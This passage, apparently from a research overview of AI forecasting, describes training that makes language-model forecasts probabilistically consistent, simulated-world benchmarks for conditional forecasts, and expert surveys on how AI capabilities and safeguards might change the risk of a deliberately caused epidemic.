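The training questions came from ForecastBench and had all resolved before March 2026. The test used 1,587 later questions, released between May 10 and July 5, after the small model had come out. Yuan and colleagues trained the model three times with different random seeds and averaged the results.

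| Measure | GPT-5.1 | After revision | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.152 | 0.138 | −9.3% |
| Squared error of the sum, event and opposite | 0.047 | 0.005 | −89% |
| Squared error of the sum, partitions | 0.224 | 0.022 | −90% |
| Average excess in nested series | 0.019 | 0.003 | −83% |

The square roots of the errors are easier to interpret. Before revision, the sum of the probabilities of an event and its opposite was typically off from 100% by about 22 percentage points, and the sum for a partition by about 47. After revision, the sums were typically off by 7 and 15 points. Because they still differed from 100%, a bettor could make money from the revised forecasts.

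GPT-5.1 was also less accurate when it forecast the opposite of a question, with a Brier score of 0.176 instead of 0.152, although the two questions are logically equivalent. This may help explain why ArbitrageForecaster's corrections for events and their opposites backfired, since they mixed each forecast with one that was probably worse.

Yuan and colleagues compared their method with several simpler ones and with versions of itself that lacked one component. All changes in this table are relative to GPT-5.1's original forecasts:

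| Method | Brier score | Violations, opposites and partitions | Violations, nested series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Without the reasoning | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| Without the consistency term | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| With ten runs of one question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −58% | −50% |
| Plain average of ten runs | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Projection | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
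| GPT-5.1 told to obey every rule | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

The last row shows the trade-off between consistency and accuracy most clearly. GPT-5.1 received the questions, its earlier probabilities and a list of the rules, but not its earlier reasoning. Its revised forecasts satisfied every rule but were less accurate. Projection improved accuracy slightly. That gain was not guaranteed, because the guarantee covers the total score over each set of questions, while the test scored only the original question in each set.

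Withholding the reasoning from the trained model reduced its accuracy gain from 9.3% to 2.7%, about the same gain as projection, but hardly affected the consistency gains. So the probabilities alone can remove most contradictions, but most of the improvement in accuracy depends on the reasoning. The model without the reasoning could still read the questions, so the 9.3% gain probably doesn't come from learning how often certain types of ForecastBench question resolve "yes".

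The related questions, however, don't seem to have made the forecasts more accurate. The model did about as well when it read ten runs of the same question and when its training ignored consistency, with no significant difference in Brier score from the full method (p = 0.78 and p = 0.70). This counts against the idea that evidence gathered for one question improves the answer to another. Apparently the accuracy came from having a trained model reread the reasoning, and the extra consistency came from the related questions and the consistency term. The full method therefore avoids the trade-off, but there is little sign that consistency itself improved the forecasts.

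Training for accuracy alone makes forecasts somewhat more consistent, as the version without the consistency term shows. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) found a weaker effect in a smaller model trained to forecast by reinforcement learning. The model's arbitrage violations fell by 15% overall, but it became less consistent about events and their opposites.

Averaging ten runs is a strong alternative to the full method. It needs no training, and the difference in Brier score between the two could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). The full method produced clearly more consistent forecasts, but an organization could average ten runs of every question in a set and then project the averages. That would remove every violation of the supplied rules and might keep most of the accuracy gain, though it would take about 70 runs per set instead of seven. Yuan and colleagues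 did not test this combination. They also used only one original forecaster, GPT-5.1, which was a year old when the study appeared, so the gains could be smaller with newer models.

### An example with AI, export controls and epidemics

The method covers opposites, partitions and nested events. Conditional probabilities are not on the list, and these are the forecasts that connect AI to biosecurity and regulation. Suppose an AI forecaster gives the following invented probabilities, where "the capability" means AI systems that give expert-level help with virology by the end of 2028, and all the other events have the same deadline:

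| Forecasts | Rule they break | Can the method enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Capability 60%, no capability 48% | The two must add up to 100% | Yes, as opposites |
| Chip export controls tighter 40%, unchanged 45%, looser 30% | The three must add up to 100% | Yes, as a partition |
| Epidemic with over 1 million deaths 0.4%, over 10 million 0.6% | The deadlier epidemic can't be more likely | Yes, as nested events |
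| Any large epidemic 0.4%, large epidemic and capability 1.2% | Both together can't be more likely than one alone | Yes, if someone supplies the combined question |
| Capability 60%, epidemic given capability 2%, both 0.4% | 60% × 2% = 1.2% | No |
| Capability 60% overall, 40% given tighter controls, 50% otherwise | The overall figure must lie between the other two | No |

The fourth row is only a partial success, because the system builds each set around a single question. It would put the capability and the epidemic in separate sets and compare them only if someone wrote the combined question and specified how it relates to the others. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their method takes such relations as given and that it costs too much to apply to large numbers of related forecasts.

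Some forecasts also look wrong without breaking any rule. The forecaster might, for example, give the capability a 65% chance under tighter controls and 50% otherwise. This could be a mistake, since the controls are meant to slow AI development, or the forecaster might expect governments to tighten controls because the capability is close. Yuan and colleagues suggest "soft" constraints as future work. These could represent the expectation that controls slow development without requiring every forecast to satisfy it.

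The method could handle conditional forecasts by revising the probabilities of four combinations that form a partition: "capability and epidemic", "capability without epidemic", "epidemic without capability" and "neither". Dividing the first probability by the sum of the first two would then give the chance of an epidemic given the capability. However, small errors in the joint probability would change the result substantially. On the invented numbers, an error of one percentage point would move it from 2% to 0.3% or 3.7%, and in the test the sums of the revised partitions still missed 100% by 15 points.

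Adding a squared-error penalty for violating the product rule to the training loss would be easy, but the penalty would be tiny for contradictions between small probabilities. The contradiction in the fifth row would add only 0.000064 to the loss before weighting.

Averaging runs doesn't solve the problem either, and can create a contradiction. Suppose one run gives 80% for the capability, 3% for an epidemic given the capability and 2.4% for both, while another gives 40%, 1% and 0.4%. Each run obeys the product rule, but their averages don't. The averages are 60%, 2% and 1.4%, and 60% × 2% is 1.2%. The guarantee behind projection also fails here, because its proof requires any average of coherent forecasts to be coherent.

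A simple rule, such as always trusting the figure calculated from the conditional forecasts over the direct answer, wouldn't work for every model. Potash compared the two on problems with known answers. Where they disagreed strongly, the calculated figure was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini 3.8 Flash. For Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the direct answer had the smaller average error. A model might learn which figure to trust from the reasoning behind each, but it would need to train on many conditional questions with known answers.

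## Scoring conditional forecasts in simulated worlds

Conditional questions with known answers are scarce because people can observe only what happens under the condition that occurs. If a government restricts AI help with virology and no epidemic follows, nobody can score forecasts of what would have happened without the restriction. Forecasts that assumed the restriction can be scored, but a single outcome barely distinguishes a forecast of a 2% chance of an epidemic from one of 0.5%.

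Researchers can save the state of a simulated world, change one thing and rerun the simulation from that point as often as they like. They can then compare a conditional forecast with how often the outcome occurs in those runs.

### Earlier tests of people and AI systems

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, applied this idea to human forecasters in its FOCUS program, announced in 2017. The program studied counterfactual forecasts, which IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* defines as statements about what would have happened if circumstances had been different. For example, a review of an intelligence failure might conclude that analysts would have avoided it by double-checking their assumptions. Such conclusions become lessons for next time, although nobody can check them against real history. IARPA therefore had hundreds of people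 forecast outcomes in complex simulations.

AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones in a test by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) in about late 2025, which was the first sign of the problem. According to Alexander, who gives no figures, the systems seemed to misunderstand what a conditional question means. The ForecastBench results that Bastani and colleagues published for FRI around that time cover only ordinary questions.

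ForecastBench originally included paired questions, which could also have yielded conditional probabilities by division. But the organizers paired questions only by source, so most pairs were probably only weakly related. FRI is working on a new test of conditional forecasts and expects results in early 2027.

### How replays produce a true probability

FRI has built a benchmark around simulations (Lee, Merrill and Karger, *ForecastBench-Sim*, 2026). The June pilot used Freeciv, an open-source strategy game modeled on *Civilization*, in which computer-controlled civilizations found cities, trade and fight. The researchers paused each game at turn 60 and continued it only once, so every question still had a single outcome. However, they could edit the saved game before continuing it, for instance by giving a civilization 500 extra gold or a republican government.

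As a placebo, the pilot also included questions worded as conditionals with nothing changed in the game. Claude Opus 4.5's Brier score hardly changed (0.165, compared with 0.169 for the ordinary wording), so conditional phrasing by itself didn't make that model's forecasts less accurate.

For the full version in November, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, added two more simulators and replaced the single outcome with an estimate of the true probability. They proceed in four steps:

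1. They run a simulated world to a chosen point and save its complete state. This is the snapshot.
2. A program writes a world report, a text document with the current state of the world, the history of its main quantities and the events so far. The models see only this report and the questions.
3. The researchers continue the world from the snapshot 1,000 times, each time with different random numbers. Each continuation is a replay.
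4. The share of replays in which an event happens is its true probability.

The same replays also give conditional probabilities. If two civilizations go to war in 400 of the 1,000 replays, and one of them loses its capital in 100 of those 400, the chance of losing the capital given war is 25%. For an interventional forecast, where someone brings the condition about, the researchers impose the condition at the snapshot and run another 1,000 replays.

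Once the researchers know the true probability p, they can subtract the part of the expected Brier score that no forecaster can avoid. For a forecast of q, this leaves the excess score, (q − p)². A forecast of 30% for an event with a true probability of 20% has an excess score of 0.01. In the real world, the same forecast would score 0.49 if the event happened and 0.09 if it didn't, so a researcher would need many such questions to detect an excess of 0.01.

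Squared errors are tiny for rare events, so for those Lee and colleagues use the excess loss under a logarithmic scoring rule, measured in bits:

p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The "true" probabilities are estimates from repeated replays of the simulation. With a thousand replays, the margin of error for a probability near 50% is about three percentage points. The benchmark accepts conditions that hold in as few as 100 replays, which widens the margin to about ten points. Running more replays would narrow it, and a thousand replays of a simulated city take less than two minutes on one processor core.

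The test covered 24 models, from Meta's Llama 4 Scout to Anthropic's Claude Fable. Lee and colleagues compared the models' scores with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many public benchmarks into one measure of general ability. They also compared the models with base rates. A question's base rate is its average true probability in the other worlds of the same simulator, such as other cities or games.

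### Rare disasters in simulated cities

Micropolis is the open-source release of the city-building game *SimCity*. Lee and colleagues ran 15 of its built-in cities without a mayor, so nobody built or demolished anything. They paused each city after 20 and 30 game years and asked 25 yes-or-no questions about each of four periods, the longest being ten years. The questions included whether a nuclear meltdown would occur and whether the city would have two or more earthquakes. Some disasters occur at a fixed rate, while others depend on the state of the city.

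Of the 3,000 questions, 940 had a true probability above zero but no higher than 5%, with an average of 1.5%. All 24 models overestimated the probability of these events, with average forecasts between 5% and 30%. For an event with a true probability of 1.5%, the penalty is 0.025 bits for a forecast of 5% and 0.42 bits for a forecast of 30%.

Some overestimation was unavoidable because the researchers selected these questions for their low true probabilities, information the models didn't have. A forecaster who is right on average over all questions will tend to be too high on those whose true probabilities turn out to be low. But this can't explain why some models' forecasts were six times as high as others'. The more capable models overestimated less. Of the 24 models, 16 scored better than the base rate, and GPT-5.5 had the lowest loss, at 0.048 bits, compared with 0.124 for the base rate.

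Overestimating rare events can also hide the link between two of them. Suppose the yearly risk of a large epidemic is 0.5% without some AI capability and 2% with it, so the capability quadruples the risk. A forecaster who overestimates both figures by three percentage points would give 3.5% and 5%. The difference is still 1.5 points, but the capability now appears to raise the risk by less than 50%.

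In Freeciv, models could also score well on rare events by giving low probabilities to everything, as the nine models that beat the base rate did. The models' average forecasts for rare events ranged from 13% to 34%, compared with a true average of 2%. Claude Sonnet 5 had the best score of all 24 models on these events but ranked 22nd on events with true probabilities between 5% and 95%, so a test that included only rare events would have made it look like an excellent forecaster.

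### Updates in the right direction but of the wrong size

For the conditional questions, Lee and colleagues played eight games of Freeciv to turn 60, with five civilizations in each, and replayed every game 1,000 times to turn 210. A model first answered an ordinary question, such as whether two civilizations would reach a cease-fire by turn 120. The researchers then told it one fact about turns 61 to 90 and asked the question again. The most common facts were that a civilization had lost at least three cities and that two civilizations had gone to war. Some facts were irrelevant, such as the growth of a civilization that the question didn't concern.

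In 185 of the 400 combinations of a question and a fact, the fact changed the true probability by more than five percentage points. In those cases, the models revised their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time, depending on the model. These models therefore don't seem to misunderstand conditional questions in the way FRI suspected in 2025.

They were much worse at judging how much to revise. The average revision was 17 points, while the facts changed the true probabilities by only 7 points on average. An invented example with these two averages shows the consequence. Suppose the true probability that a civilization will have at least 12 cities at turn 120 is 50%. In the replays where it loses three cities by turn 90, the figure is 43%. Two models hear about the loss, and both lower their forecasts by 17 points:

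| | First forecast | Revised forecast | Excess score before | Excess score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 33% | 0.0049 | 0.0100 |
| Model B | 70% | 53% | 0.0729 | 0.0100 |

Both "before" scores compare the first forecast with the conditional probability of 43%. Model A started with exactly the right probability and revised it in the right direction, but its error doubled, so it would have done better to ignore the news. A forecaster who starts from the right probability gains from an update only if it goes in the right direction and is less than twice as large as it should be, which here meant less than 14 points.

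Model B made the same oversized revision, but its score improved a lot because the revision happened to correct an earlier mistake. A better score after news therefore doesn't prove that a model revised its forecast by the amount the news warranted.

When a fact changed the true probability by ten points, the models revised their forecasts by about ten points on average. But they also made large revisions when the fact hardly mattered, so they did not exaggerate every update by the same factor. The fact's estimated effect was less than three points in 174 of the 400 cases. Lee and colleagues report a correlation of 0.59 between the models' average revision and the true change. Combined with the one-for-one average response, this implies that a ten-point revision corresponded to a true change of only about three and a half points. Users of these forecasts could reasonably have shrunk every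 revision to about a third of its size, although the right factor would differ for another set of questions.

On average, the models' forecasts were about as accurate after they learned the fact as before. Only seven of the 24 models improved overall, and Claude Fable, the most capable by the Epoch index, got worse. The drop in accuracy came mainly from 56 cases in which the fact and the question concerned the same quantity, such as a fact that a civilization had lost three cities and a question about how many it would have later. In these cases, 23 of the 24 models became less accurate. They may have simply subtracted the lost cities, without allowing enough for the civilization to found or capture others in the 30 or more turns that remained. Large civilizations also have more cities to lose, so losing three is partly a sign that a civilization is large.

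No model beat a forecast based only on how often the event happened in other games, without the revealed fact. This base rate had an excess score of 0.064, compared with 0.089 for the best model, OpenAI's o3. But the result is weaker evidence of poor conditional reasoning than it seems, because most of the models' error was already present in their first forecasts. A forecaster who knew the true probability of each event and ignored every revealed fact would have scored 0.015. The models also failed to beat the base rate on ordinary Freeciv questions with true probabilities between 5% and 95%, where the correlation between their forecasts and the truth was 0.19.

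The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the models, because the base rate draws on thousands of replays of other games, while the models saw only one report. For real conditional forecasts, the lesson is to get the ordinary forecast right first. Someone estimating how an AI capability changes the risk of an epidemic should probably begin with the historical rate of epidemics, because an error in that rate can easily exceed the effect of the capability.

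### Epidemics with and without a vaccine

The third simulator, Starsim, models individual people who infect one another. Lee and colleagues created four epidemics, each in an isolated region of 5,000 people. The epidemics differ only in how easily the disease spreads, measured by the basic reproduction number, R₀, which is the number of people that one case infects when everyone is still susceptible. The world report covers the first 20 days and states the properties of the disease. Models then forecast how many more people will become infected by day 40 or 60, giving five percentiles.

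In the interventional version, the report adds one sentence about a vaccination campaign on day 21. The campaign reaches 25%, 50% or 90% of the population, and the vaccine lowers the chance of infection at each exposure by 95%. The table gives the median number of new infections between day 20 and day 40 in 1,000 replays:

| R₀ | Infected by day 20 | No vaccine | 25% vaccinated | 50% vaccinated | 90% vaccinated |
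|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 431 | 1,669 | 863 | 388 | 55 |
| 2.4 | 1,129 | 2,845 | 1,813 | 964 | 161 |
| 3.0 | 2,316 | 2,276 | 1,629 | 1,023 | 242 |
| 3.9 | 3,994 | 865 | 655 | 449 | 139 |

Vaccinating a quarter of the population cuts new infections by 48% in the slowest epidemic, because each prevented infection also prevents later ones. In the fastest epidemic it cuts them by only 24%, because four fifths of the population have already had the disease. A forecaster who assumed that 25% coverage means 25% fewer infections would be close in the fastest epidemic but would predict only about half the actual reduction in the slowest.

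The forecasts under vaccination were fairly good. For these numerical questions, the excess score measures the distance between the forecast percentiles and the replays, divided by a fixed number of people so that the two dates are comparable. The baseline that ignored the vaccine used the number of new infections in the other three epidemics without vaccination and scored 2.86. All 23 models that answered every question did better, and 22 of them also did better than if they had repeated their own no-vaccine forecasts. GPT-5.6 Sol had the best score, 0.18, and DeepSeek V3 the worst, 1.82. More capable models usually did better, with a rank correlation of 0.67.

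The forecasts without vaccination had a harder competitor. Epidemiologists have long used a pair of equations, the SIR model, to describe how an epidemic spreads. With S for susceptible people, I for infectious people, N for the population and β for the transmission rate, they are

dS/dt = −βSI/N

dI/dt = βSI/N − I/10

where the 10 is the average number of days that a person stays infectious. Lee and colleagues started these equations from the day-20 figures in the report and calculated the new infections. The results were within 2% to 12% of the true median on every question. Only seven of the 24 models beat this forecast, even though it is a single number with no allowance for uncertainty. Everything the calculation needed was in the report, so most models failed to use information that they had. The researchers did not run the equations for the vaccination questions, and nobody knows how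 many models would have beaten them there.

Models that forecast well without the vaccine did not always forecast well with it. GPT-5.4 Nano, a small model, was the most accurate on the eight questions without vaccination but came 18th of 23 on the 24 questions with it. With so few questions, chance could explain part of that drop. The scores also measure how well a model forecast infections in a vaccinated population, rather than how well it estimated the vaccine's effect. A model that misjudged the effect could still come close if an error in its baseline offset the mistake.

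The vaccine in Starsim had an enormous effect, so any sensible use of it beat a forecast that ignored it, while most of the facts revealed in Freeciv changed little. The report for Starsim also stated how the disease and the vaccine work. Because of these differences, the results don't show that models handle interventions better than revealed facts. No comparable account exists of how AI capabilities affect epidemics, so in this respect that question is much more like Freeciv. A forecaster would have to guess how many people want to cause an epidemic, what stops them now, and how much of that obstacle a better AI system would remove.

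### From simulated worlds to real questions

Lee and colleagues tested models without search or other tools, and at the lowest reasoning setting where they could, which made them weaker than a full AI forecaster. Four models had no control for reasoning level, and the setting had no effect on DeepSeek V4 Flash. With somewhat more reasoning on 200 ordinary Freeciv questions, five of seven models improved, but all seven still did worse than a constant forecast of 50%. This single increase doesn't show much about how the models would perform at the highest settings.

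Tools could matter more, because a system that could run code might download Freeciv for free, play a few hundred games and calculate the base rates that beat every model. It could also solve the epidemic equations. Newer models such as GPT-6 and Gemini 4, which were not tested, might also do better.

Part of the measured error may be unavoidable, because the replays start from the complete saved game while the models are given only a summary. In the epidemics without a vaccine, the SIR forecast proves that the summary contained enough information for a good answer, but there is no such proof for Freeciv. Lee and colleagues did at least rule out simple misreading in the June pilot, where nine models answered questions about the current state of the game almost perfectly.

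Neither version compares AI systems with people on conditional questions, so neither tests the FRI experts' belief that top superforecasters still make better conditional forecasts than AI systems. The pilot included ten human participants, but they answered only 24 ordinary numerical questions.

Lee and colleagues also examined whether models that score well in the simulators are good at forecasting real events. They combined the scores from all three simulators and compared the resulting ranking with three rankings based on real events. The correlation was 0.90 with Metaculus's FutureEval, 0.86 with Prophet Arena, which uses questions from live prediction markets, and 0.37 with ForecastBench. But the combined score also had a correlation of 0.86 with the Epoch index, a measure of general ability. After the researchers adjusted for general ability, the correlations with the real-world rankings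 fell to 0.59, 0.67 and −0.25, and none was clearly different from zero. Models with greater general ability seem to do better in the simulators too, but there is no firm evidence yet of a more specific connection between simulated and real-world forecasting. FutureEval and ForecastBench also use ordinary questions rather than conditional ones, so agreement with them can't confirm that skill at conditional forecasting carries over to the real world.

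The best evidence of transfer from simulated worlds to the real one is that models set the upper end of their long-range forecasts too low in both. The true value should exceed a forecaster's 75th percentile at most a quarter of the time. In the strategy game Freeciv, it did so 56% of the time at 150 turns ahead. Lee and colleagues then asked 28 models to forecast historical measles counts in US states, using seasons that began between 1928 and 1962. At 20 weeks ahead, the counts exceeded the 75th percentile 82% of the time. Both tests used ordinary forecasts, however, and nobody has run the same comparison for the size of updates.

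Alexander argues more generally for the method that, although the real world is harder to forecast than a game, it isn't obvious that the gap between ordinary and conditional forecasts differs between the two. That is a reasonable starting point, but the gap depends on the question. A model that is good at deducing a vaccine's effect from stated rules may be poor at guessing what the loss of a city implies.

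Simulated worlds could also supply training material, because researchers can generate as many conditional questions with known answers as they need. Lee and colleagues suggest using these questions for reinforcement learning. It is unknown whether a model trained this way would get better at real conditional forecasts.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) is a dashboard on which several leading AI models estimate the real-world risk of catastrophes every week, including biological ones. The models also estimate how those risks would change if AI capabilities advanced faster or slower than expected. They do their own research, which the models in the simulations could not do. Still, if the Freeciv results carry over to these forecasts, the direction of the estimated changes deserves more trust than their size.

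## Expert forecasts of epidemic risk given AI capabilities

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) is the largest study of how AI might change the risk of an epidemic. Williams, Righetti and colleagues asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then asked how that risk would change if language models reached certain capabilities, and if companies and governments adopted certain safeguards. The survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025, according to TIME.

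### Who answered, and what they said

Of the 46 experts, 27 had worked in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and the rest in only one. They included faculty at leading molecular biology laboratories, researchers at think tanks and people who had attended workshops on AI and biosecurity. The survey team invited about 1,500 experts and warned them that answering would take 5 to 15 hours, so only about 3% finished. People already worried about AI were perhaps more willing to give up that much time, which would push the forecasts up.

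The survey described thirteen capabilities and asked the experts to assume that a model had demonstrated each one in the first quarter of 2026. One was matching a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks for help with experiments that have gone wrong. For the safeguard questions, the experts assumed that AI had enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to make live influenza virus. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives these medians for the experts:

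| Assumption | Yearly risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None (the baseline) | 0.3% |
| A model matches a top team of virologists on the test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on both models and DNA orders | 0.4% |

An increase in annual risk from 0.3% to 1.5% means one such epidemic about every 67 years instead of about every 330. Since each would kill at least 100,000 people, the increase amounts to at least 1,200 expected deaths a year.

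The safeguards on models were protections against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals, and a requirement that companies keep the weights of the most capable models private. The other safeguard was a law in major economies requiring sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to check their customers and orders. In the forecasts, these measures together removed 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that the influenza scenario had added, and brought the risk in the scenario with 10% of non-experts close to the baseline. The 0.4% forecast assumes all the measures are in place, so a government that could pass only the screening law might not get the same benefit.

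The superforecasters' results were similar to the experts'. This is somewhat surprising, because superforecasters in a 2022 tournament had mostly given lower biological risks than the specialists (Williams, *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*). *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) also found a comparable rise, from 0.15% to 1.0% a year, using a six-parameter model of attacks by individuals and very small groups. But Righetti helped write both studies, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement between separate teams would be.

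### What the fivefold rise compares

The 0.3% baseline is an unconditional forecast. It already includes some chance that AI reaches the capability, so it isn't the risk in a world without that capability. Write C for "a model matches the top virologists by early 2026" and E for the epidemic. The law of total probability then gives the missing figure:

P(E | not C) = [P(E) − P(C) × P(E | C)] / [1 − P(C)]

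Suppose one person gave both medians, 0.3% overall and 1.5% with the capability. The risk they must expect without it depends on how likely they think the capability is:

| Chance of the capability | Risk without it | Risk with it, as a multiple of the risk without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.29% | 5.2 |
| 5% | 0.24% | 6.3 |
| 10% | 0.17% | 9 |
| 15% | 0.09% | 17 |
| 20% | 0% | no limit |

If the capability's probability is above 20%, the forecasts contradict each other, because the epidemic risk from scenarios with the capability would alone exceed the overall risk. In general, a condition with probability P(C) can multiply a risk by at most 1/P(C), so a fivefold rise is possible only if the forecaster considers the condition fairly unlikely. The fivefold figure also understates the contrast between a world with the capability and one without it, because the overall risk already includes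 scenarios with the capability.

These multiples don't necessarily measure the effects of the capabilities. A test score can't cause an epidemic, and a developer could raise the score by training a model on similar questions without making it much more useful in a laboratory. The experts presumably took the score as a sign of other things, such as models that could guide a beginner through real experiments, or fast AI progress in general. Some of the rise could then come from a common cause of both the score and the risk. Several other capabilities on the list led to increases of about the same size, which may be because many experts read each of them as a sign of the same general progress. The capabilities could also be about equally dangerous, so the similar increases are only weak evidence that experts read them this way.

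*The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a critical review from December 2024, argues that a confident answer about AI and biological risk needs both a sound theory of how AI would increase the risk and a robust way to test that theory. Experts answering a survey question about a test score must each supply their own theory. The influenza scenario is closer to an interventional forecast, since it assumes that AI has already changed what people can do. Its median of 1.25% is probably better evidence about the effect of AI than the better-known 1.5%, though the scenario assumes much more than a good test score.

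### A condition that already held

The median respondent thought no model would match the top virologists until after 2030. After seeing the forecasts, the researchers worked with SecureBio, a nonprofit that tries to prevent pandemics, to find out how well teams of virologists did on the test. As of April 2025, about two months after the survey closed, OpenAI's o3 already matched the best of five teams. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks models had probably also reached a second capability on the list, giving strong answers to long questions about creating biological threats.

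Models have improved a lot since then. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, gives the language model Beam a score of 52% on the test's text-only questions, compared with a reference figure of 21.1% for human experts. A top team of experts would presumably do better than 21.1%, but the gap is large. Beam tied for third among 13 models with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which comes from a company that publishes its models' weights. The experts' 0.4% forecast assumed that the most capable models would stay private, so that measure isn't in place.

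A forecaster who gives a 1.5% chance of an epidemic if C holds, and who then learns that C holds and nothing else relevant, should raise their overall forecast to 1.5%. If they planned to keep it at 0.3% instead, a bettor who knew this in advance could profit without risking a loss. The bettor would sell them a ticket for $1.50 that pays $100 if an epidemic occurs and is refunded if the capability never arrives. If the capability arrived, the forecaster would value the ticket at 30 cents, and the bettor could buy it back at that price and keep $1.20. If it never arrived, the bettor would simply refund the $1.50.

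But the experts also learned that a model had reached the capability more than five years earlier than most of them expected. Someone who expected this to happen after 2030 was probably imagining a system much more capable than o3, and could reasonably conclude that the test was easier than it looked. That would justify a conditional forecast below 1.5%, but going back to 0.3% would be harder to justify, because it would imply that the result carries no information about the risk. Progress since o3 may also have produced systems closer to what the experts had in mind.

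The experts answered separate questions about each capability, and their answers, P(E | C) and P(E | D), where D is the second capability, do not determine P(E | C and D). If both results are signs of the same general progress, the risk given both might still be about 1.5%. If each removes a different obstacle for an attacker, the risk could be several times higher.

The experts' forecast for 2028 can rise fivefold, from 0.3% to 1.5%, without any change in the actual risk. If 1.5% is correct for a world in which models passed the test by early 2026, then it was the correct figure for 2028 all along, and 0.3% was too low because the experts misjudged how close AI was to passing it. The forecasts therefore don't support TIME's report of the finding, which ran under a headline that today's AI could make pandemics five times more likely and said the risk might have grown that much in a year.

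The Forecasting Research Institute told TIME in July 2025 that it planned to survey the same experts again, but nobody has published evidence on whether they revised their forecasts. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes the closest substitute, a later panel of 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists. The institute surveyed this panel after August 2025, when o3's result was already public. The panel's median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3%. It fell to 0.2% after the panel saw the disappointing results of a laboratory trial of AI assistance.

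This is imperfect evidence of a failure to update, because the panels differed and some members of the second may not have known about o3's result. The second panel also forecast a slightly broader outcome, which included outbreaks with at least $1 trillion in damages. If anything, that should have raised its forecasts. Probably the simplest explanation is that the second panel thought the test mattered less than the first panel did. In that case, the 1.5% was the first panel's reaction to a hypothetical result, and the second panel reacted less to the real one.

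### Medians of very small probabilities

Forecasters disagree widely about risks this small. In the later panel, a quarter of the answers were at or below 0.005% and a quarter were at or above 1%, so the middle half spanned a factor of 200. The chart in the 2025 study shows 95% confidence intervals, but these show how far the median might move with a different sample of experts, not how much the experts disagreed. For 46 answers, such an interval runs roughly from the 17th lowest to the 30th, so it would be the same whether the five highest answers were 3% or 30%.

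The choice of the median also matters a great deal when answers are this far apart. Suppose five experts give 0.001%, 0.005%, 0.3%, 1% and 5%. The median is 0.3%, the mean is 1.26%, and the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms, is 0.09%. The mean is 13 times the geometric mean, while the capability multiplied the experts' actual median by only five. A planner who thinks each expert is equally likely to be right should use the mean, since it is then the overall chance of an epidemic. But the mean depends heavily on one or two high answers, and with rare events it's very hard to tell whether those come from insight or carelessness.

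Like averages, medians can also contradict each other when every expert is coherent. Here is an invented panel of three coherent experts:

| | Chance of the capability | Risk with it | Risk without it | Overall risk | Risk with it ÷ overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 10% | 1.5% | 0.05% | 0.195% | 7.7 |
| Expert 2 | 40% | 0.6% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.0 |
| Expert 3 | 50% | 4% | 0.2% | 2.1% | 1.9 |
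| Median | 40% | 1.5% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.0 |

The medians for the overall risk and the risk with the capability are the same as in the real study. But a 40% chance of the capability and a 1.5% risk with it would make the overall risk at least 0.6%, twice the median of 0.3%. The 20% ceiling on the chance of the capability therefore applies to a single forecaster who puts the overall risk at 0.3% and the risk with the capability at 1.5%, but a panel with those medians can exceed it.

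The last column is more of a problem for the study's main result. The ratio of the two medians is five, but the median of the experts' individual ratios is only two, and nobody on the panel gave both 0.3% and 1.5%. The Forecasting Research Institute writes that "the median expert" thinks the risk rises from one figure to the other, though possibly no single expert thinks this. The typical rise within one expert's answers is a separate statistic that would better summarize how much experts think the capability matters.

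If every expert puts the risk at least as high in one scenario as in another, the median will be at least as high too. It is therefore puzzling that the median was 1.5% if a model did well on the virology test but 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, which sounds much more alarming. If the same experts answered both questions, at least one of them must have considered the test result the greater danger. The difference may mean very little, since the median of 46 answers is the midpoint between the 23rd and 24th, and 1.25% could be halfway between answers of 1% and 1.5%. Even so, one would expect the influenza scenario to have a clearly higher median, and because it doesn't, it's hard to put much weight on the exact size of either figure.

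One way to get coherent group forecasts is to average the experts' joint probabilities, then divide by their mean probability of the capability. In the invented panel, the mean chance of the capability is 33.3% and the mean chance of both the capability and an epidemic is 0.80%, so the group's conditional forecast is 2.4%. That is 2.8 times its mean overall risk of 0.87%. This method gives more weight to the conditional forecasts of experts who thought the capability likely. That seems right once the capability has arrived, because those experts understood AI progress better, though they may not have understood epidemics better.

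### AI forecasters on the same questions

No one has published AI forecasts for the thirteen capability questions or the safeguard questions. The closest thing is the Forecasting Research Institute's AIRO dashboard. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) explains that the dashboard takes the median forecast of four leading models, which at the September launch were GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. The models forecast human-caused epidemics, among other things, but an epidemic can qualify because of illness or economic damage as well as deaths.

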